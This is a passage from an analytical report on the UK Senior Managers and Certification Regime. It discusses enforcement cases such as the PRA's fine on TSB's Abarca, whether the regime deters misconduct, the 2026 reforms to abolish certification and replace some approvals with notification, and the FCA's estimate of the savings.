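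SABIS, a sister company of TSB, had built the system and was to run it with many subcontractors. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) quotes Abarca's statement of responsibilities, which made him responsible for designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the outsourcing relationship with SABIS. About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Parts of that letter were expectations rather than reports of completed work, and some subcontractors had qualified their own confirmations. Abarca told the board that TSB could rely on SABIS's confirmation, but he had not established whether SABIS had challenged what its subcontractors said. He also had not made TSB formally reassess SABIS after problems with each of the services that went live early.

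The PRA found that he had broken the Conduct Rule requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. It fined him £81,620 after a discount for settling, but acknowledged that he had played a key part in postponing the migration, which had been planned for November 2017.

The case seems to have had every element needed for a Duty of Responsibility action. The PRA had already found TSB in breach, Abarca was responsible for the activity, and the steps he took were inadequate. The PRA may have preferred the Conduct Rule because using it meant not having to prove the bank's breach again in the case against him. Macfarlanes pointed out that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board, which left open whether a manager could be liable for failings by subordinates. Because Abarca settled, no court has examined how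 much checking would have been enough.

### Weak deterrence, or work done out of sight?

The simplest reading of this record is that the regime frightens few people. Investigations are rare and slow. Ashurst found that the 101 FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average. The FCA has pointed to five recent investigations that reached a public outcome in under 16 months, but these are few, and Ashurst believes the FCA now favours cases in which the firm has already admitted wrongdoing.

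Staley approved the Epstein letter 17 months after paying his first fine, which is some evidence against the view that the fines deter. But one man's conduct proves little about thousands of others, and he faced an unusual choice. Candour would probably have harmed him badly and at once, while the letter would harm him only if the emails surfaced.

Many of the 28 cases closed without action may never have been promising. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, told the same Lords committee that enforcement staff had investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door". If so, the low success rate partly reflects poor selection of cases. The closures don't show that the managers involved had done nothing wrong.

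The regime may instead work mainly through supervision, control over appointments, and pay. Linklaters says the FCA favours supervisory intervention and saves full investigations for the most serious suspected harm. In 2025/26 the FCA opened 265 intervention cases and secured 92 voluntary requirements, which are restrictions or duties that a firm agrees to. That is far more activity than the enforcement record contains, but the totals cover the FCA's work generally and do not measure how often a senior manager changed course or left as a result.

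The FCA does sometimes use its power over senior appointments. In the case that led to the Upper Tribunal's *Saranac Partners Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024), it was not satisfied that a firm's proposed chief executive was fit and proper. It also withdrew approval from a serving chief executive, Mr Markou, and the Court of Appeal largely agreed with the FCA, according to A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal overturns Upper Tribunal decision* (2025). But no decision is published when a candidate withdraws after a difficult interview, so contested cases are a poor guide to how many unsuitable candidates the approval process stops. That number matters more now that a 2026 Bill would allow firms to notify the FCA of some appointments instead of seeking pre-approval, as Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) explains.

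Losing pay may have hurt Staley more than the fine did. The two lapsed awards had a combined maximum value of about £6.6 million. On the FCA's assumption that he would have received roughly 36% of that, they were worth about £2.4 million, more than twice the fine the Tribunal imposed. But Barclays cancelled them only after the FCA had ruled against him, so the loss resulted partly from enforcement and cannot count as an alternative to it. Supervision probably also depends partly on enforcement, since firms have more reason to accept a supervisor's demands if they think an investigation could follow.

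On the public evidence, the case for weak deterrence is stronger than the case for supervision, because it rests on published outcomes rather than largely on events that outsiders cannot see. The regulators could do a lot to settle the matter by publishing how many applications they refused, how many candidates withdrew after they raised concerns, and why they closed each of the 28 cases. The case for supervision would be stronger if many people with serious problems in their past had withdrawn, or if managers had fixed the problem or lost their posts before the FCA dropped an investigation. If most of the closed cases involved apparent breaches that the FCA could not prove or took too long to pursue, the case for weak deterrence would look right.

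The PRA could also test whether a single case changes behaviour. Banks change computer systems fairly often, and their supervisors can see the board papers. If banks began commissioning more independent checks on suppliers soon after the Abarca fine in April 2023, but not after the much larger fine on TSB four months earlier, that would be good evidence that penalties on individuals deter even when they are small and rare.

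## What is being cut from the regime, and what could be lost?

The government announced a review of the regime in December 2022. On 30 March 2023 the Treasury called for evidence on the legislation behind it, and the FCA and PRA published a joint discussion paper alongside the call, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The regulators have since simplified some rules, and they now propose to abolish the Certification Regime.

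Most people who replied in 2023 seem to have wanted a lighter regime rather than none. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) reports widespread support for streamlining the regime without undermining its benefits. The main complaints were about requirements that Parliament had set in law. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) singled out annual recertification and the wide range of roles covered as adding cost for limited benefit.

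The Treasury consulted again in 2025 and received 58 responses, in which firms gave more detail. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of assessments a year, which took up the time of HR, compliance and line managers. Several said the certificate had become a formality. Firms also disliked having to submit a new statement of responsibilities when someone covered a job temporarily or a reporting line changed. Many objected to reporting minor Conduct Rule breaches, particularly because they did not know what the regulators did with the information.

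Slow approvals particularly frustrated firms recruiting from abroad. But some of the delay came from foreign employers' references and criminal records checks, which regulators could not fix by working faster. Several firms also told HM Treasury that personal accountability itself deterred candidates, especially Americans. The reforms are meant to preserve that accountability, so they can do little about this complaint.

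On 15 July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA each opened a consultation, all aiming to cut the regime's burden by 50% while keeping accountability robust. Phase 1 would cover what the regulators could change under their existing powers, and Phase 2 would need new legislation. They set the 50% target before they had worked out most of the cuts, and they did not quantify how much extra risk they would accept.

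### Phase 1: what firms now do differently

The regulators published the Phase 1 rules on 22 April 2026, and most took effect two days later. The change to the 12-week rule, which lets someone cover an unexpected vacancy in a senior role without approval, is probably the most useful for firms. Firms previously had to obtain the regulator's approval within the 12 weeks. They now have 12 weeks to apply, according to the FCA's announcement, and the candidate can stay in the role until the regulator decides (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

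Suppose a bank's head of risk leaves without warning on 1 March and her deputy steps in. Under the old rule, he needed approval by 24 May. The regulator had up to three months to decide, so its decision might have come too late even if the bank had applied on the first day. Under the new rule, the bank can apply as late as 24 May, and he can stay in the job until the decision, which might come in late August. The bank avoids a gap at the top of its risk department, but someone the regulator has not vetted could run it for almost six months.

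Other changes save smaller amounts of work. Under the FCA (2026) rules, a criminal records check remains valid for six months, and firms no longer need one for an internal move. Since July, firms have not had to certify the same person separately for overlapping functions. Mondaq puts the reduction in certification roles at about 15%, although the number of certified people need not fall. The FCA also raised by 30% some of the financial thresholds at which solo-regulated firms count as "enhanced" and face the fullest version of the regime.

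Phase 1 also tightened the reference system slightly. FCA guidance now gives firms four weeks instead of six to answer a reference request. According to Linklaters, if someone leaves before an internal misconduct investigation has finished, the old employer should consider mentioning it. This could make it harder to escape a bad record by resigning early, but a firm that fears a lawsuit could still say nothing, because it is only expected to consider disclosure.

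The government also wants to shorten the legal deadline for deciding senior manager applications from three months to two. The FCA and PRA already voluntarily report their performance against a two-month target. The Treasury's 2026 response gives no figures for how long approvals take, even though delay is part of the justification for the reform. If the regulators now decide most cases well within two months, delay is a weaker reason for removing approval altogether.

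### Phase 2: the Bill and the October proposals

The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill on 19 May 2026. The Bill contains the legal changes that Phase 2 needs, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). It had not become law by 4 November, when *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) discussed its potential.

The Treasury plans to take the Certification Regime out of statute and let the regulators decide which senior appointments need only a notification. It would also repeal the detailed legal requirements on statements of responsibilities, Conduct Rules training and the reporting of breaches. The regulators could put versions of all these into their own rulebooks.

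The move from statute to rulebook matters even if the rules stay the same at first. The Treasury says Parliament put so much detail into law because confidence in regulatory oversight was low after the financial crisis. After the move, a future FCA or PRA could weaken the requirement for statements of responsibilities without asking Parliament. That would be a bigger loss than losing the certificates, because clearer responsibility is the regime's best-supported benefit. Some firms worry instead that the regulators will rebuild the old burdens in their own rules or keep changing those rules.

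Part of the present burden comes from the regulators rather than Parliament. The Treasury at first thought that the law forced the regulators to designate a large number of senior roles, and it planned to amend the law. After further legal analysis, it concluded that the regulators could already reduce the number, and it dropped the amendment.

One less noticed change in the Bill could improve the regulators' control over appointments by letting firms apply for approvals that are conditional or limited in time. At present firms cannot request these, and a regulator that wants to impose such limits must issue formal warning and decision notices, which can carry a stigma. This helps explain why the PRA had rarely used the power by 2020. Under the Bill, a regulator with doubts about a candidate could more easily agree to a trial period.

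The FCA and PRA opened their Phase 2 consultations on 22 October 2026. The table lists the main proposals, as described by EconoTimes and by Norman (2026) in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*.

| Part of the regime | Present rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| About 139,000 certified staff | The firm certifies each person every year | The firm still checks that relevant staff are competent and suitable, but issues no certificate |
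| Non-executive senior managers | The regulator approves them in advance | The firm vets them and notifies the regulator |
| Core executives | The regulator approves them in advance | No change |
| Discipline of most other staff under the Conduct Rules | The firm reports formal warnings, suspensions, dismissals and pay cuts | The firm reports only final written warnings and dismissals, and has up to 14 months to do so |
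| Duty of Responsibility and the senior manager Conduct Rules | Apply to all senior managers | No change |

The switch to notification would apply to some senior roles at dual-regulated and enhanced firms. The Treasury also intends to let the regulators require pre-approval at a particular firm for a role that normally needs only notification. The consultations close on 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to settle the rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them in during the second half, if Parliament has passed the Bill.

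### Would anyone miss certification?

Firms would still have to check their staff, and other rules on pay, training and competence already apply to many of them. The case for abolition is that the annual certificate adds work without improving these checks. A significant majority of the Treasury's respondents agreed, but most of them had an interest in the outcome. Almost all of the 54 organisations and groups the Treasury lists are firms, trade associations or professional bodies, and only the Financial Services Consumer Panel clearly represents consumers.

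A small minority argued that certification reinforces accountability below senior managers, and some feared that standards would diverge, particularly in smaller firms. In 2019 the FCA found that most banks could not show they assessed certified staff effectively. This suggests that the checks were often poor and that little would be lost by abolishing them. But if many firms assessed staff badly even when the law required it, there is reason to doubt that they will do it well under a looser duty.

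The annual cycle forces a firm to reassess someone it appointed years ago. Without it, a firm with good managers will probably still notice when an adviser's conduct deteriorates, but a firm that wants to keep a profitable adviser will have one fewer occasion when someone must sign a form saying he is fit for the job. Abolition would also end the public registration of these staff, so customers and other employers would lose a way to look them up.

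Part of the duty to obtain references depends on the certified category. If that category disappears, the new rules must define another group of staff whose past employers firms must ask for references, or the reform will undo some of the improvements Phase 1 has just made.

Some respondents suggested less drastic options, such as ending the annual review or narrowing the range of roles, while keeping certification in law. Most supporters of reform replied that small changes would achieve little because the rigidity came from the legislation. That is unconvincing, since Parliament could amend the legislation. Requiring a certificate on appointment, and a new assessment only when a person changed role or a concern arose, would remove most of the repetition and keep a clear legal duty to check.

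In April the FCA still described the next step as "a more proportionate replacement for the Certification Regime". The October proposal leaves firms with a general responsibility to check people, which may be the only replacement.

### Notification instead of approval

The argument over senior managers is different because the regulator would give up a decision it now makes itself. Supporters expect faster hiring, easier succession planning and more regulatory attention to the jobs that matter most. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the reduction in roles facing enhanced checks as support for growth. *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurance underwriters at Lloyd's of London, wants the changes sooner.

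The savings for firms are more certain than any boost to economic growth. Katharine Braddick, the PRA's chief executive, called sustained growth the key economic question when she presented the proposals, but added that regulation is "rarely the determinative factor".

Lawyers have warned that notification could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. Some of the Treasury's respondents said, for example, that a foreign parent company could press its UK subsidiary to appoint someone unsuitable, and no independent official would assess the candidate first. They also feared that supervisors would learn less about turnover among senior managers.

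The FCA accepts part of this criticism. It says reduced oversight could raise risk by leaving regulators with less information and fewer preventive tools, and it points to firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability as safeguards. But accountability mostly works after the damage is done. A regulator can refuse a doubtful candidate before they start the job, whereas removing them later requires evidence and often a long dispute. This is a poor time to rely more heavily on enforcement, because the FCA's investigations are slow and there is no known penalty under the Duty of Responsibility.

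The proposals keep pre-approval where it has most obviously been useful. The FCA could still object to a proposed chief executive, as it did at Saranac Partners. The roles due to lose pre-approval are mainly non-executive, and large firms should be better able to vet candidates than small ones.

But non-executives are supposed to challenge the executives, so a weak one can be dangerous without running any part of the business. The case of Paul Flowers, the Co-operative Bank's former non-executive chairman, shows that an unsuitable person can reach the top of a bank's board, but the approval system in force at the time did not stop him. If the new rules extend notification to chairs of boards and risk committees, the regulators should explain why firms would screen candidates better than that system did.

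### Is £230 million a year a good price?

The FCA estimates that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they spend on complying with the regime. That implies firms now spend about £434 million a year (229.9 ÷ 0.53) and would still spend roughly £204 million. Ending certification would save less than about £1,650 a year for each certified person, because that figure includes savings from the other changes.

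Firms would also spend a one-off £61.7 million on the transition. The FCA estimates the net benefit over ten years at £1.91 billion in present value, which counts later savings for less than immediate ones.

Ignoring transition costs, the gain would disappear if weaker checks caused about £230 million of extra harm a year. Including those costs, spread over the ten years, lowers the threshold to a little over £220 million.

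The published account of the FCA's estimate gives no figure for this harm, and the headline number appears to exclude it. At 3.5%, the discount rate normally used in British government appraisals, ten years of savings are worth between £1.91 billion and £1.98 billion, depending on whether the first year's saving is discounted. Subtracting the transition costs leaves £1.85 billion to £1.92 billion. The FCA's £1.91 billion falls within that range, which leaves little room for a substantial allowance for harm. The FCA may have used a different rate or timing, but the simplest reading is that it described the risk in words and counted only the savings and transition costs.

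Extra harm would have to reach £230 million a year to cancel the saving, which is about seven failures like TSB's every year, each with £32.7 million in redress. That seems very unlikely to result from ending certificates and notifying the regulator about some non-executives. For ordinary misconduct and operational failures, the reform probably passes the test comfortably.

It is much harder to say this about rare disasters. The last bank rescue cost £133 billion at its peak. If the reform raised the annual chance of another rescue on that scale by about one in 580, the expected cost would cancel the saving. The £133 billion is only a rough guide, because it includes money the government later recovered and leaves out the much wider damage to the economy. Nobody could detect a change in risk that small or show that the reform would cause it. But anyone who confidently claims a net benefit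 of £1.91 billion is assuming that the reform has practically no effect on the risk of a crisis.

Firms would keep the savings unless competition led them to pass some on, while customers and taxpayers would bear much of the harm from a bad appointment.

A separate estimate for each proposal would help. Firms certify about 139,000 people a year, more than twenty times the number of senior manager approvals the two regulators gave in 2024–25, so most of the saving probably comes from ending certification. The risk of a very large loss probably depends more on who sits on the boards of big banks and insurers than on certification. If both guesses are right, the regulators could keep pre-approval for the most important non-executives and still deliver most of the £230 million saving.
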